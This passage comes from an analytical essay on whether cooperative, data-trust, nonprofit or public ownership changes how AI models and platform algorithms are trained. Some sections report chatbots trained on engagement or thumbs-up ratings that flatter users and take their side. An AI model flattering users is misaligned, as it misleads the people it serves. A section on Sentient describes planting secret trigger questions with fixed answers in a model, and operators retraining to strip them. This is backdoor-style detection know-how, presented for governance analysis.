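DeYoung and colleagues found only limited evidence of cheaper loans, which seems to contradict Shahidinejad, most likely because they compared each institution's average income per dollar lent, whereas he compared individual mortgages. Credit unions specialise in car loans and personal loans, which usually carry higher rates than mortgages, so their average can be similar to that of banks even if they charge less for each kind of loan. Van Rijn's figures also suggest that borrowers gain. According to UW–Madison, he estimates that members saved $4.3 billion on car loans in 2019, when the tax exemption was worth about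 $2.0 billion. But if credit union borrowers are safer than their credit scores suggest, some of that $4.3 billion is a discount that their lower risk would have justified at any lender.

Credit unions that convert to mutual savings banks look like a more direct test. In *Credit Union to Mutual Conversion*, Heinrich and Kashian (2008) studied 175 institutions, including some that had converted, and found that the converted ones offered worse rates than credit unions did. A mutual savings bank has no outside shareholders but does pay income tax, so the difference in rates may reflect tax more than investor ownership. Kashian told American Banker that he thought tax explained a large part of it. He also conceded that the study didn't compare the same institutions before and after they converted.

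Credit unions in Canada and Australia would be a good test, since they have lost the nonprofit status that exempts American ones from tax. If they still offer better prices than comparable banks, that would be stronger evidence for member ownership than any of the American studies.

Critics also question who receives the subsidy. Hodge notes in *It Is Time to Wean Credit Unions off Taxpayer Subsidies* that credit unions began as lenders to low-income working and rural households. DeYoung and colleagues cite a government study which found that 31% of credit union members had low or moderate incomes, compared with 41% of bank customers.

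### From loans to chatbots

The case for member ownership is fairly good on price. Credit union members seem to get better rates than customers of small banks, though by less than simple averages suggest. A good part of the difference comes from credit unions' tax exemption. Much of this evidence doesn't apply to AI.

| Credit unions | AI developers |
|---|---|
| Better treatment mostly means a better price for a standard product | Better treatment mostly means a product that behaves differently |
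| Credit reports record what happened to borrowers | Hardly anyone records what happened to people who took a chatbot's advice |
| A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower can't repay | A developer seldom loses money directly if its advice turns out badly |
| Members' deposits, which the government insures, fund the lending | Users bring no comparable pool of money |
| Federal law exempts them from income tax | A new cooperative couldn't count on an exemption |
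| A small lender can offer much the same mortgage as a large one | A small developer's model may be much weaker |

The most important difference from an AI developer is that a credit union can pass its savings on to members without redesigning the mortgage, and members can check the rate themselves. A credit union's problem is most like an AI developer's when it decides how to treat members who have fallen behind on payments or stopped paying attention. The record there is mixed, because credit unions are slightly more lenient than banks towards people in arrears but rely heavily on overdraft fees.

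The third row also affects how we read the figures on late payments. Credit unions have a financial interest in whether loans are repaid because they usually keep the loans they make. An AI developer has no comparable stake in what happens after its chatbot advises someone to skip a family dinner, whoever owns the developer. A cooperative could create a similar incentive by tying its managers' pay to what members report several months after asking for advice.

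## Did platform cooperatives build different algorithms?

A credit union can treat its members better by charging them less for an ordinary mortgage. A platform cooperative, which runs an online business such as ride-hailing or music sales, may also have to decide how its software assigns jobs, sets prices and rates workers. Those rules are a closer parallel to a training objective than a mortgage rate is. If worker-owners want different things from software than investors do, cooperatives' rules should differ from those of investor-owned platforms.

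The main case is The Drivers Cooperative, a driver-owned ride-hailing company in New York that formed in 2020 and issued its first ownership certificates in May 2021. *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) draws on 16 interviews, mostly with founders, drivers and staff, and on three months of fieldwork in 2024, when the cooperative was in crisis and people were reluctant to talk. It examines how the cooperative and its app broke down, but doesn't describe the rule that matched riders to drivers. The best account of that rule is *Start-up The Drivers Cooperative steers community transport while experiencing 12x growth*, a promotional post by Erik Forman, one of the founders, on the website of Google Maps, the cooperative's supplier.

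### The nearest driver

For on-demand rides, the app assigned the driver who could arrive soonest, based on travel time in traffic rather than straight-line distance. It also booked trips back to back so that drivers spent less time without passengers. Other riders, many of them people with disabilities going to medical appointments, booked in advance. For these trips, the cooperative entered the rides and available drivers into routing software that Google had designed for delivery companies, and the software calculated the most efficient routes.

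An investor-owned platform could have chosen the same rules. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) describes sending the nearest driver as simple and near-optimal. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) reports that Uber's matching depends on more than closeness, but doesn't give the full formula. Uber's Trip Radar feature shows drivers several nearby requests, lets them mark the ones they want, and then gives priority to closeness and short waits. Uber's drivers may therefore have had more say over a particular ride than the cooperative's owners did.

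A dispatch rule that favoured drivers was available. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which Bokányi and Hannák compared sending the nearest driver with giving priority to the drivers who had earned least. Sending the nearest driver widened the gaps between drivers' earnings, while prioritising the lowest earners narrowed them and, under some patterns of travel, also raised average earnings.

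A cooperative could mix the two by giving each free driver a score and sending whoever scores lowest:

score = minutes away + λ × dollars earned so far today

If λ is zero, the nearest driver always gets the ride. Suppose one driver is 3 minutes away and has earned $140, while another is 6 minutes away and has earned $60. The second driver gets the ride if λ is above 0.0375, meaning members would make a passenger wait an extra minute to help a driver who is about $27 behind. Members could vote on λ, much as a chatbot's owners could vote on how much weight hearts get in a reward. Neither Forman nor Tortorici mentions the cooperative considering anything like this.

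The cooperative may have had too few drivers for its choice of algorithm to matter, since any rule picks the same driver when only one is free nearby. It had signed up thousands of drivers, but by summer 2024 fewer than 50 drove full-time and about 50 more drove part-time or occasionally. Its sister cooperative in Colorado has roughly 1,200 drivers and 2,000 rides a month, according to Trend Hunter's *Drivers Cooperative–Colorado Launches Its Driver Owned App* (2026), a short AI-assisted summary. That is fewer than two rides per driver a month, so most of them must earn their living elsewhere, quite possibly under an investor-owned company's algorithm.

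### A promise that the software could not measure

The cooperative came closer to a worker-first objective in how it paid people. From February 2022, drivers who signed up for a shift of at least four hours, attempted every trip and arrived on time for the first one were supposed to earn at least $30 an hour. The cooperative made up any shortfall from its commission:

top-up = $30 × hours worked − pay from trips (or zero, if that is negative)

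This gives the cooperative a new financial reason to care who gets the next ride. If a driver is below the guarantee, each extra dollar of trip pay saves the cooperative a dollar of top-up. If the driver is above it, the cooperative saves nothing. A cooperative trying to save money would therefore send rides to drivers below the guarantee, which is close to the rule in the simulation.

But the guarantee depended on knowing how many hours drivers had worked. Khafagy (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of NYC’s Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, reports that the cooperative used Limosys, dispatch software for limousine companies, which recorded trips but not hours. Staff kept spreadsheets, and drivers phoned a call centre to report their time. Steven Suway, a former data engineer at the cooperative, says he repeatedly warned Forman that the data to support the guarantee didn't exist.

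The cooperative later automated the payments. By November 2023, it said it had paid drivers $9.0 million for trips and $225,000 in top-ups, which is about 2.5% of the trip payments. The low figure could mean that most drivers already earned close to $30 an hour, that few shifts qualified, or that the records missed some hours. Three drivers told Khafagy they hadn't received the guaranteed rate. Another said he made only $15 or $16 an hour after expenses, but this doesn't by itself show that the cooperative broke its promise, because the guarantee applied before vehicle expenses. Forman estimates in *Top Dead Center* that these expenses take half of what a New York driver earns.

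The cooperative's supporters describe its ordinary pay terms inconsistently. Aspen Institute's *Erik Forman, Co-Founder, The Drivers Cooperative* gives a commission of 15%, compared with 25 to 40% at the large companies, with fares 5% below Uber's and pay 30% higher. The Workers Lab's *Innovator Update* gives the same 5% fare discount but puts pay only about 10% above the city's minimum.

Both could be roughly right. A ride that costs $20 on Uber would cost $19 on the cooperative's app, and the driver would keep $16.15. That is 10% more than an Uber driver would get if Uber took 27% of the fare, and 30% more if it took 38%. Either way, the driver earns more because the cooperative keeps less of each fare, which a company could also do without changing how it assigns rides.

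### Drivers judging drivers

The clearest difference was in how passenger complaints were handled. Drivers elected a Driver Board, whose members looked into each case and heard the driver's side. Forman told the Mozilla Foundation that drivers would lose the right to drive only in the most extreme cases (Mozilla Foundation's *Move over Uber these drivers are taking ownership of their industry*). He argues that complaints on the big apps often follow patterns of racial and religious bias, and that some passengers complain hoping for a free trip.

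Uber and Lyft do offer appeals, but drivers and their advocates say the process favours the companies. In Chicago, ride-hailing platforms removed more than 30,000 drivers and reinstated fewer than 4% of them (Walk-Morris, 2026, *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*). Some of those drivers presumably deserved to be removed, and Forman gives no comparable figure for the cooperative. Still, investor-owned platforms seem to value their control over removals. Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing New York City over a law that would require them to be more open about removals (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*).

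| Decision | The Drivers Cooperative | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets an on-demand ride | Driver with the shortest travel time | Closeness and other factors; drivers can request some rides |
| What the driver earns | A rate per mile and minute above the city minimum; $30 an hour on some shifts | Rider's payment minus a share that varies |
| Who judges complaints | Elected drivers | The company, with an appeals process |

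The cooperative had people judge drivers instead of writing a fairer algorithm to do it. This was one of the few things its drivers directly controlled. Khafagy reports that the Driver Board could certify new members, coach and discipline drivers, and adopt the drivers' manual. It could only advise a separate Board of Directors on money, and decisions about the software were mostly about money. Some drivers told Tortorici that the app incorporated their views, but the rules that most clearly favoured drivers over passengers were the ones drivers had the formal power to set.

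### Who wrote the software, and who paid for the rides

The cooperative started with $300,000 in loans from lenders sympathetic to cooperatives and later raised about $1.6 million through crowdfunding. It spent $600,000 on its app in 2022 alone. An engineer in New York cost $150 to $200 an hour, while a driver earned $20 to $40, and many drivers therefore felt that the app was using up money that could have gone to them. Around ten members of the technical team resigned together that summer. They blamed Forman's management, but he attributed the resignations to a class divide between professional engineers and immigrant drivers.

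By late 2023, according to a driver's message that Tortorici quotes, engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying drivers. When Tortorici tried to book a ride from a New York airport in April 2024, the app didn't work because the cooperative had stopped paying Google for its maps. Meanwhile, Forman and some of the engineers had kept developing the software through a separate company and were offering it to cooperatives in other cities. Tortorici describes the result as a split between the cooperative and its app. The two had reconnected by September 2025.

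In between, the New York drivers depended on Access-A-Ride, the city's transport service for people with disabilities. The transit authority paid for the trips, a contractor passed them to the cooperative, and the cooperative went back to dispatching them through Limosys. Drivers had complained that their own app couldn't verify completed trips, which let brokers withhold payment. The software therefore had to meet the broker's requirements before it could offer the drivers anything special. An AI cooperative that rented another company's model and relied on one large contract would be in much the same position, whatever its members had voted for.

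### Twenty-seven survivors

Few platform cooperatives have had the money to do better. For *Mapping Platform Cooperatives* (2025), Tortorici contacted about 245 organisations, and 86 replied. Only 27 were active cooperatives that ran mainly online and mainly as platforms. He also identified more than 60 that had failed or gone quiet. These numbers don't give a survival rate, because he couldn't count active cooperatives that didn't reply.

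Of the 27, 14 had revenue of $50,000 or less in 2023, and six had more than $1 million. *Un’alternativa al capitalismo digitale* (Tortorici, 2026), a set of slides on the same survey, shows that 14 had raised $100,000 or less since they began and three had raised more than $1 million. These amounts would pay for few engineers at New York salaries.

Thirteen of the 27 cooperatives said they used data to improve their algorithms and other digital infrastructure, while seven said they didn't collect or use data from their digital interactions. The survey didn't establish what those algorithms were meant to achieve. We also can't assume the algorithms served worker-owners, since only 15 of the cooperatives said members were their largest group of workers.

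CoopCycle, a federation of around 40 bicycle-delivery cooperatives, avoids one of New York's problems by sharing the cost of software. Its members jointly own and govern a single platform and adapt it to local needs, so a small group of couriers doesn't have to build its own. Tortorici describes this arrangement but not how the software assigns deliveries. The method may vary between cooperatives because they adapt the software in different ways.

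Bharat Taxi, which launched in India in December 2025, has much richer backers. India's Ministry of Cooperation promoted it, and public bodies and large established cooperatives helped found it. That support may spare it the shortage of money that held back the New York drivers, but it also makes Bharat Taxi a poor test of whether ownership changes the algorithm. If its software treated drivers unusually well, the government's priorities could explain the difference as easily as the drivers' votes.

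### Would staff-owners put users first?

The New York drivers don't seem to have gained much by making passengers worse off. Fares were generally lower than on the big apps, passengers got the nearest driver, and drivers who wanted the $30 guarantee had to attempt every trip. The complaints process shifted power from passengers to drivers, though, and the bylaws gave passengers only a consultative role. Forman says complaints were rare, but also that people who chose the cooperative wanted its drivers to do well, so its passengers were probably more forgiving than Uber's.

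Competition may have protected passengers more than the drivers' goodwill did, because passengers can compare fares and waits on two apps before booking. Chatbot users can't compare how much two chatbots flatter them in the same way, so an AI developer owned by its staff would have more freedom than a drivers' cooperative to put its owners' interests ahead of its users'.

Staff who own an AI developer might not have very different interests from investors. In the earlier example of an advertising-funded chatbot, the engaging design earned $3 more per user than the helpful one but gave each user $4 less benefit. Staff owners would receive the $3 as pay, while users would bear the $4 loss, so on money alone the staff would choose the engaging design, just as shareholders would. Giving staff a vote would more predictably change how the company disciplines its employees than how its model answers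 questions about a family quarrel.

Staff have one advantage over shareholders and drivers, because some of them know what the model is being trained to do. The testers who thought OpenAI's April 2025 update felt slightly off would have been harder to ignore if they had owned part of the company and could vote on the update's release. But they would have had only a few votes among thousands, and most of their colleagues would have seen the results of a live test in which users liked the new version.

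## Can a data trust or data cooperative steer how models are trained?

Data trusts and data cooperatives try to give people influence over AI developers they don't own by controlling training data the developers need. They pool many people's data, or the legal rights over it, and let developers use it only on certain terms. In principle, those terms could specify what developers may reward a model for.

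Suppose 50,000 people who ask chatbots for personal advice agree to record how things turned out six months later. A woman who skipped her sister's birthday dinner, for example, would report whether the two were speaking again. Developers have plenty of data on return visits but hardly any on outcomes like these. The participants could pool their records and license them on condition that a developer uses them to decide which version of a model to release, and never to predict who will keep chatting.

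### From members' rights to a developer's reward

Members of a data trust or cooperative first have to give it rights it can enforce. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, argue that members should pool the legal rights they already have over their data, rather than claim to own it. They compare these rights to those of someone whose land borders a river, who can use the water but has to respect the neighbours upstream and downstream. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, lets people obtain copies of their data and object to some uses of it. Receiving 50,000 objections at once could be expensive for a developer that can easily ignore one.

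In a data trust, trustees negotiate terms with developers. They must follow the aims written into the trust and have a legal duty of undivided loyalty to its members. In a data cooperative, members usually elect a board to negotiate for them. Trustees instructed to protect members' long-term interests could refuse to license data for a model trained on thumbs-up ratings, which can reward flattery, even if most members enjoyed being flattered. An elected board that did the same might be voted out. Members who disagree with their trustees can leave, and Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different aims so that those members have another one to join.

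The developer also has to accept the terms and keep to them, and a breach can be very hard to detect. For example, the finished model might not clearly show whether the developer had kept a promise not to reward engagement. Garrido-Merchán draws on Elinor Ostrom's research into shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Those that lasted tended to have monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that grew with the seriousness of the offence. A data pool could similarly employ an auditor with access to the training code, and respond to breaches with a warning, then a fine, then loss of the licence.

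Losing the licence is a weaker threat once training is over, because a model keeps what it has learned unless the developer retrains it. A pool therefore has more leverage if it supplies new records each year. It could also keep the data on its own computers and require developers to send their training code there, so its staff could read the reward function before running the code. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) defines a "secure processing environment" of this kind for sensitive public-sector data, where the operator supervises everything done with the data. This arrangement could work for a small medical model, but a cooperative is unlikely to have enough computers to train a frontier model.

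### The Data Governance Act

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 defines data cooperatives as organisations of individuals, sole traders or small firms that help members decide what to consent to and negotiate terms for them. The members still give consent themselves, because people can't waive their rights under the GDPR. Members could therefore accept worse terms elsewhere even after their cooperative has negotiated good ones.

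The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to repeal it and move its rules into another law, the Data Act. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, supported this in its June draft. It considered the current rules too strict for data intermediaries (organisations that arrange data sharing) to find a sustainable business model. Registration would become voluntary, and intermediaries could sell other services more easily.

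The draft's definition of intermediaries covers services that exercise people's data rights, but the draft does not define data cooperatives separately. The definition of intermediaries excludes services that deal mainly in copyright-protected content, so novelists who pooled their work would have to rely on copyright instead. The digital rights group EDRi warns in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the safeguards meant to make intermediaries trustworthy could become nominal.

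EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament isn't expected to settle its own until February 2027. A draft report from two of its committees contains new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

Another part of the same package could weaken data pools more. The governments want to let developers train on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Developers often rely on this argument already, but its legality has been disputed, and the change would write it into law (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). People would keep the right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

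Suppose 100,000 people have asked one chatbot about family quarrels, and 10,000 of them belong to a pool. If the developer needs consent to train on their messages, the pool is a convenient place to get it. If the developer can use the messages of anyone who hasn't objected, it can train on the other 90,000 people's messages without dealing with the pool.

### What a pool is worth to a developer

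A pool's bargaining power depends on how much better its data are than the developer's next-best source:

most the developer will give up = (model's value with the pool's data) − (model's value with the next-best data, after paying for those data)

The developer's costs include the licence fee and any profit it loses by obeying the pool's conditions. The figures below are invented. Suppose a condition on rewards would cost a developer 2% of the model's value.

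| Pool | Model's value with the pool | Value with next-best data, after costs | Most the developer will give up | Cost of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of a small language | $2 million | $0.7 million | $1.3 million | $0.04 million |
| Records of a rare disease | $30 million | $12 million | $18 million | $0.6 million |
| Ordinary chatbot conversations | $5,000 million | $4,999 million | $1 million | $100 million |

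The first two developers would accept the condition and could still pay a substantial fee. The chatbot developer would refuse the condition even if the data were free, because it can use its own users' conversations or generate them with another model.

Even unusual data may not be enough to change how a company trains its main product. A condition on rewards costs the company more when the whole product is worth more, while the pool's leverage depends only on the value its data add. The pool that recorded how advice turned out would have more leverage than one with ordinary conversations, but its data would have to add $100 million to the chatbot's value before the developer agreed to change the rewards for the whole chatbot. The pool would have a better chance of securing a narrower condition, such as a rule about how the developer may use those records.

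Competition between pools also weakens them. Suppose a second group of patients has equally good records of the rare disease and offers them for $1 million with no conditions. The developer's next-best option is now worth $29 million instead of $12 million, so the most it will concede to the first group falls from $18 million to $1 million. The variety that Delacroix and Lawrence want would protect members from bad trustees, but it would also help developers find the pool with the weakest terms. Pools could agree on common terms, although competition authorities might object if those terms included prices.

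A cooperative's data may not stay scarce either. READ-COOP's members contributed millions of words of transcripts to the cooperative's models, but Google's Gemini still became very good at reading old letters written in English.

### What data pools have decided

MIDATA, a nonprofit cooperative in Switzerland, has run a platform for personal health data since 2015. Anyone with an account can choose which research projects may use their data, but only members have a say in running the cooperative. Researchers reported in its early years that membership cost 40 Swiss francs. Members vote on the cooperative's articles and choose its directors and auditors, according to MIDATA's *Become a member*. They also elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests, according to a newspaper article quoted in MIDATA's *My Data*.

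At MIDATA, a study needs approval from the ethics board and then from each person whose data it uses. These approvals determine who may study the data and for what purpose. One early project collected symptoms and locations from people with pollen allergies, and 8,100 people had registered for its app by July 2018. MIDATA doesn't describe any case in which it set terms for how a model was trained.

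MIDATA also isn't designed to bargain hard. In *Cooperative*, it compares itself to blood donation and says that such cooperatives work best without financial incentives. The ethics board can turn a researcher away, but members can't easily hold out together for better terms because each member decides separately about each project. Individual consent protects privacy well but reduces the collective power that a trust is supposed to create.

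The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, explored data trusts in 2018 and 2019 through three government-backed pilots on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and city services in the London borough of Greenwich. The wildlife pilot considered pooling images to train software that could recognise illegally traded animals. The ODI and its partners studied whether trusts would be useful and how they might work, but they didn't set up a working trust, so no developer had to change a model.

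The pilots also led to a dispute about what a data trust is. A legal report that the ODI published in 2019 advised against using trust law for data. Delacroix and Lawrence disagree because the trustees in their proposal would hold members' legal rights, so the trust wouldn't depend on whether data count as property. In *What are bottom up data institutions and how do they empower people*, the ODI acknowledges that people occasionally use the same term for different approaches.

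Driver's Seat was an American data cooperative for ride-hailing and delivery drivers. Drivers shared records of their trips and earnings through an app, which showed them their real hourly earnings. The cooperative sold summaries of the data to public agencies that plan transport. Drivers decided whether to share their data and the cooperative decided who could buy the summaries, but this gave them no control over how Uber or Lyft assigned rides. Those companies already had records of every trip on their own apps, so they had little reason to accept conditions in exchange for the drivers' copies.

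Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, trained its own model for its community's purposes. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that transcribes the language. Its leaders, who answer to local tribes, decided not to sell the recordings. They wrote a licence based on guardianship, under which anyone using the data needs permission and Māori should benefit. The people who controlled the data also chose what the model was for, although the contributors didn't vote on its rewards. This fits Garrido-Merchán's view that collective control of data is fragile if someone else controls the models and computers.

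Even so, Te Hiku couldn't stop others from training models on Māori speech. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model it released in 2022, on web audio that included more than 1,300 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff publicly asked where the recordings had come from and who had agreed to their use. Some of that audio may have been mislabelled, and Te Hiku's recordings may be far better for training, but OpenAI could build a usable model without accepting Te Hiku's licence.

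### Votes by token

Some developers offer contributors a share of the model instead of a licence fee. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) proposes such a scheme for Sentient, where all three work. A community would own a model, share what it earns, and use blockchain software to collect members' views on how it should behave. Schemes like this usually record each person's stake as tokens, which holders can often sell.

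Dobby, Sentient's first model under the proposal, shows that a group's values can change a training objective. Sentient further trained two of Meta's open-weight Llama models to favour personal freedom, libertarian values and cryptocurrency. But the community's part was limited, because Sentient gathered the data in a small campaign without the planned blockchain voting, and the researchers also generated artificial examples and looked for the best data mixture.

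Dobby also suggests that an owner-controlled model may serve its owners at the expense of other users. In one example from the paper, a user asks the model to pretend it has lost its savings on cryptocurrency and explain why Bitcoin is a scam. Oh and colleagues treat this request as an attack on the community's values that the model should resist. But a user deciding whether to buy Bitcoin might want to hear the best arguments against it, and owners who hold cryptocurrency have a financial interest in a model that won't give those arguments.

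Sentient would count members' views "as weighted by the stake", whereas a typical cooperative gives each member one vote. Suppose 1,000 people contribute data and receive one token each, and an investor buys 1,500 tokens. If all the contributors want to stop rewarding the model for engagement and the investor doesn't, they lose by 1,000 votes to 1,500, though in a cooperative they would win by 1,000 to 1. Contributors who sell their tokens also sell their influence, so the scheme could suffer the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe in companies.

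Counting votes by token stops people from gaining votes through fake accounts. If each account had one vote, one person could open a thousand accounts and vote a thousand times, but splitting 1,500 tokens among a thousand accounts doesn't create any more votes. A cooperative has to check who its members are, which takes work and is hard to reconcile with letting anyone join anonymously. Token voting avoids that check by giving control to whoever holds the most tokens, much as an ordinary company does with shares.

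The proposal also includes a way to catch rule-breakers. Anyone who wants to run a community's model must sign an agreement, put up money, and ask Sentient's platform for permission each time a user sends the model a question. Before release, Sentient trains the model to give particular answers to thousands of secret questions. Checkers posing as ordinary users ask these questions, and if the model gives the secret answer when the operator has no permission for that question, the operator loses money.

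Each secret question works only once, because the operator can then train the model to stop giving the secret answer. Oh and colleagues report that about 4,000 of their secret answers survived further training, compared with fewer than 100 for a simpler method. But a secret answer shows only which model someone is running. To prove that an operator had retrained it toward different objectives, the checkers would also have to show that its values had changed. This is fairly easy if the model suddenly refuses to discuss politics, but much harder if it takes users' side slightly more often in family quarrels.

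## What do nonprofit and public technology organisations optimise for?

Turning an AI company into a cooperative removes the investors and gives control to members. Public broadcasters and nonprofit AI labs show the effect of the first change without the second, because they have no shareholders and their users don't own them. If these organisations already optimise for something different from investor-owned companies, members' votes may matter less than supporters of cooperatives think.

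### Public value in the ranking

A broadcaster's recommender system decides which programmes or stories each person sees first. The simplest approach is to rank them by how likely the person is to click. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) describes two public broadcasters that also use other measures. NPO, in the Netherlands, asks thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and uses their answers to weight its recommendations. Swedish Radio lets journalists mark whether their stories serve its public service goals.

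A simple recommender of this kind could rank programmes by

score = (1 − w) × chance of a click + w × public value

where w is between 0 and 1. Suppose a quiz show has a 30% chance of a click and a public value of 0.2, while a documentary about housing has a 12% chance and a value of 0.8. The documentary takes the top place once w is above about 0.23, and the broadcaster then loses 18 clicks for every 100 people who see it there.

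The broadcaster's staff choose the weight w, much as Meta's researchers chose the weight on hearts. If the staff set w at 0.02, they could truthfully say that they ranked by public value, even though this barely changed what anyone watched. The surveys and labels therefore show what NPO and Swedish Radio want to promote, but not how much viewing they give up for it. To measure that, we would need their weights and a trial that compared rankings with and without those weights.

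People also disagree about what public value is. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) sets out four ideas of democracy and the kind of news ranking that would suit each.

| Idea of democracy | Match to the reader's favourite topics | Whose opinions should appear | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Close | No target | No target |
| Participatory | Loose | Each in proportion to its support | Medium |
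| Deliberative | No target | Each equally | Calm |
| Critical | No target | Mainly those that usually get little space | Strong |

The liberal ranking could look much like one that maximises clicks. A deliberative broadcaster would rank an angry column by a campaigner lower, while a critical broadcaster would rank it higher. Removing investors doesn't settle which ranking is right. NPO leaves part of that judgement to its audience and Swedish Radio leaves it to journalists, who may well want something different.

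Publishers that depend on paying customers can have similar aims. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a trial at an established news publisher with subscribers. The trial compared personalised recommendations with the existing ones, and measured readers' engagement and the range of topics they saw and read. The publisher planned to use these measures to decide whether to keep the new system. A subscriber who feels well informed may be more likely to renew, so a concern for diversity doesn't have to come from public ownership.

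### What the Apertus team gave up

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, develop the Apertus language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first version in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameter models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were trained. Several of the training choices made them worse at standard tests or more expensive to build.

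Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The Apertus team checked these files in January 2025 and removed all pages from sites whose owners objected, going back to 2013, even if the owner hadn't objected when the page was copied. This removed about 8% of the team's English text and 4% of the rest. The team also left some words out of the training calculation so that the model wouldn't memorise passages.

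For post-training, the team kept only examples whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use. To measure the effect, they post-trained a partly finished 8-billion-parameter model on the same examples with and without the licence filter. The filter lowered the average score on 13 tests from 0.443 to 0.417. On one strictly scored test of general knowledge, the result fell from 51% to 25%. Under more lenient scoring it fell from 54% to 39%, so part of the drop was probably due to how the model formatted its answers. The team accepted the lower scores for the sake of responsible development.

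The pretraining text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The team also wrote or collected almost 47,000 post-training examples, roughly 1% of the total, for Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers. An investor would probably not pay for this work unless a customer had asked for it.

The main training run for the larger model took about 6 million hours of computing on specialised chips. At $2 an hour, a common market price for a similar chip, the run would cost about $12 million.

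### A charter for one prompt in six

The Apertus team also wrote a charter of 11 principles for the model's behaviour, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. Under one clause, responses should "prevent unhealthy dependencies by supporting human independence in decision-making", which comes close to a rule against training for engagement.

The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Of those who took a side, an average of 97% agreed with each principle. But people judged the principles one at a time, and few would object to accuracy or courtesy. The team didn't ask them what a chatbot should do when respecting someone's choices conflicts with preventing harm. When respondents ranked the 11 principles, they put verified facts and sound reasoning first and support for collective decision-making near the bottom. The residents were commenting on a charter that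 researchers had already written, although the team plans to open it to wider participation.

The charter's effect on training depends on how the team used it. For each prompt, they collected ten replies from the model and scored them. A new reply then earned

reward = (number of the ten replies that score no higher) / 10

A reply that equals or beats eight of the ten gets 0.8, whatever the scores measure. For about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects, roughly one in six of the total, another language model scored replies by how well they followed the charter. For the other 381,000, the team used a third-party reward model that was built on Meta's Llama and ranked highly on public leaderboards.

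The charter might not help the woman who missed her sister's birthday dinner. Her question has no single right answer, but it isn't ideological, and the software that sorted the prompts agreed with human volunteers only 73% of the time. If the software classed her question as ordinary, the ready-made reward model would score the replies. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that the preference data behind such models tend to favour replies that take the user's side. A public developer whose charter opposes dependence could therefore still train its model to flatter her.

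The Apertus team trained the model partly on replies from Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. The team removed names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" from the post-training data, partly to keep Apertus from copying other models' styles. But a model trained on other models' replies probably picks up some of their habits anyway.

### A model for researchers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), it announced its Olmo models in 2023 as a way to help researchers study how language models work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a release that includes the training data, the code and saved copies of the model from each stage of training.

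Researchers need all of this to answer some questions. For example, if a model gets better at mathematics after reinforcement learning, people outside the company who can't see the pretraining data can't tell whether the model learned to reason or had already seen the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones, possibly because the models had already seen the questions. Ai2 therefore trained a separate version of Olmo 3 for studying reinforcement learning, which few paying customers would want, and removed material from its reinforcement learning data that overlapped with the earlier training data.

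Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Instruct to give ordinary users short, direct answers, using preference data that favour concise replies. A developer trying to prolong conversations would do the opposite. But short answers also cost less to produce, so a company with subscribers might make the same choice.

Ai2 doesn't always insist on full openness. *Project Greenhouse* notes that DR Tulu, Ai2's model for researching long questions, starts from another model whose pretraining data aren't fully available.

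Ettinger and colleagues compared an updated version, Olmo 3.1 Think, with Apertus and with one of Alibaba's models.

| Test | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.2 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 36.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 9.7 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| Chat, as judged by another model (AlpacaEval) | 19.9 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

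Apertus and Olmo both come from organisations without investors, yet Olmo's results are much closer to Alibaba's than to Apertus's. Olmo 3.1 Think generates long reasoning before answering, and Ai2 trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which the Apertus team had not yet done. Ai2 chose to compete on the tests that commercial developers use. The original Olmo 3 Think took 56 days to train on 1,024 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million, so a smaller computing budget doesn't explain Apertus's weaker results.

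Apertus isn't clearly ahead in languages either. In tests by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, it scored 58% on regional knowledge in 44 languages, higher than the other fully open models but lower than Alibaba's Qwen 3, which scored 71%. Alibaba's pursuit of customers around the world seems to have served speakers of many languages fairly well, though it may not help Romansh speakers.

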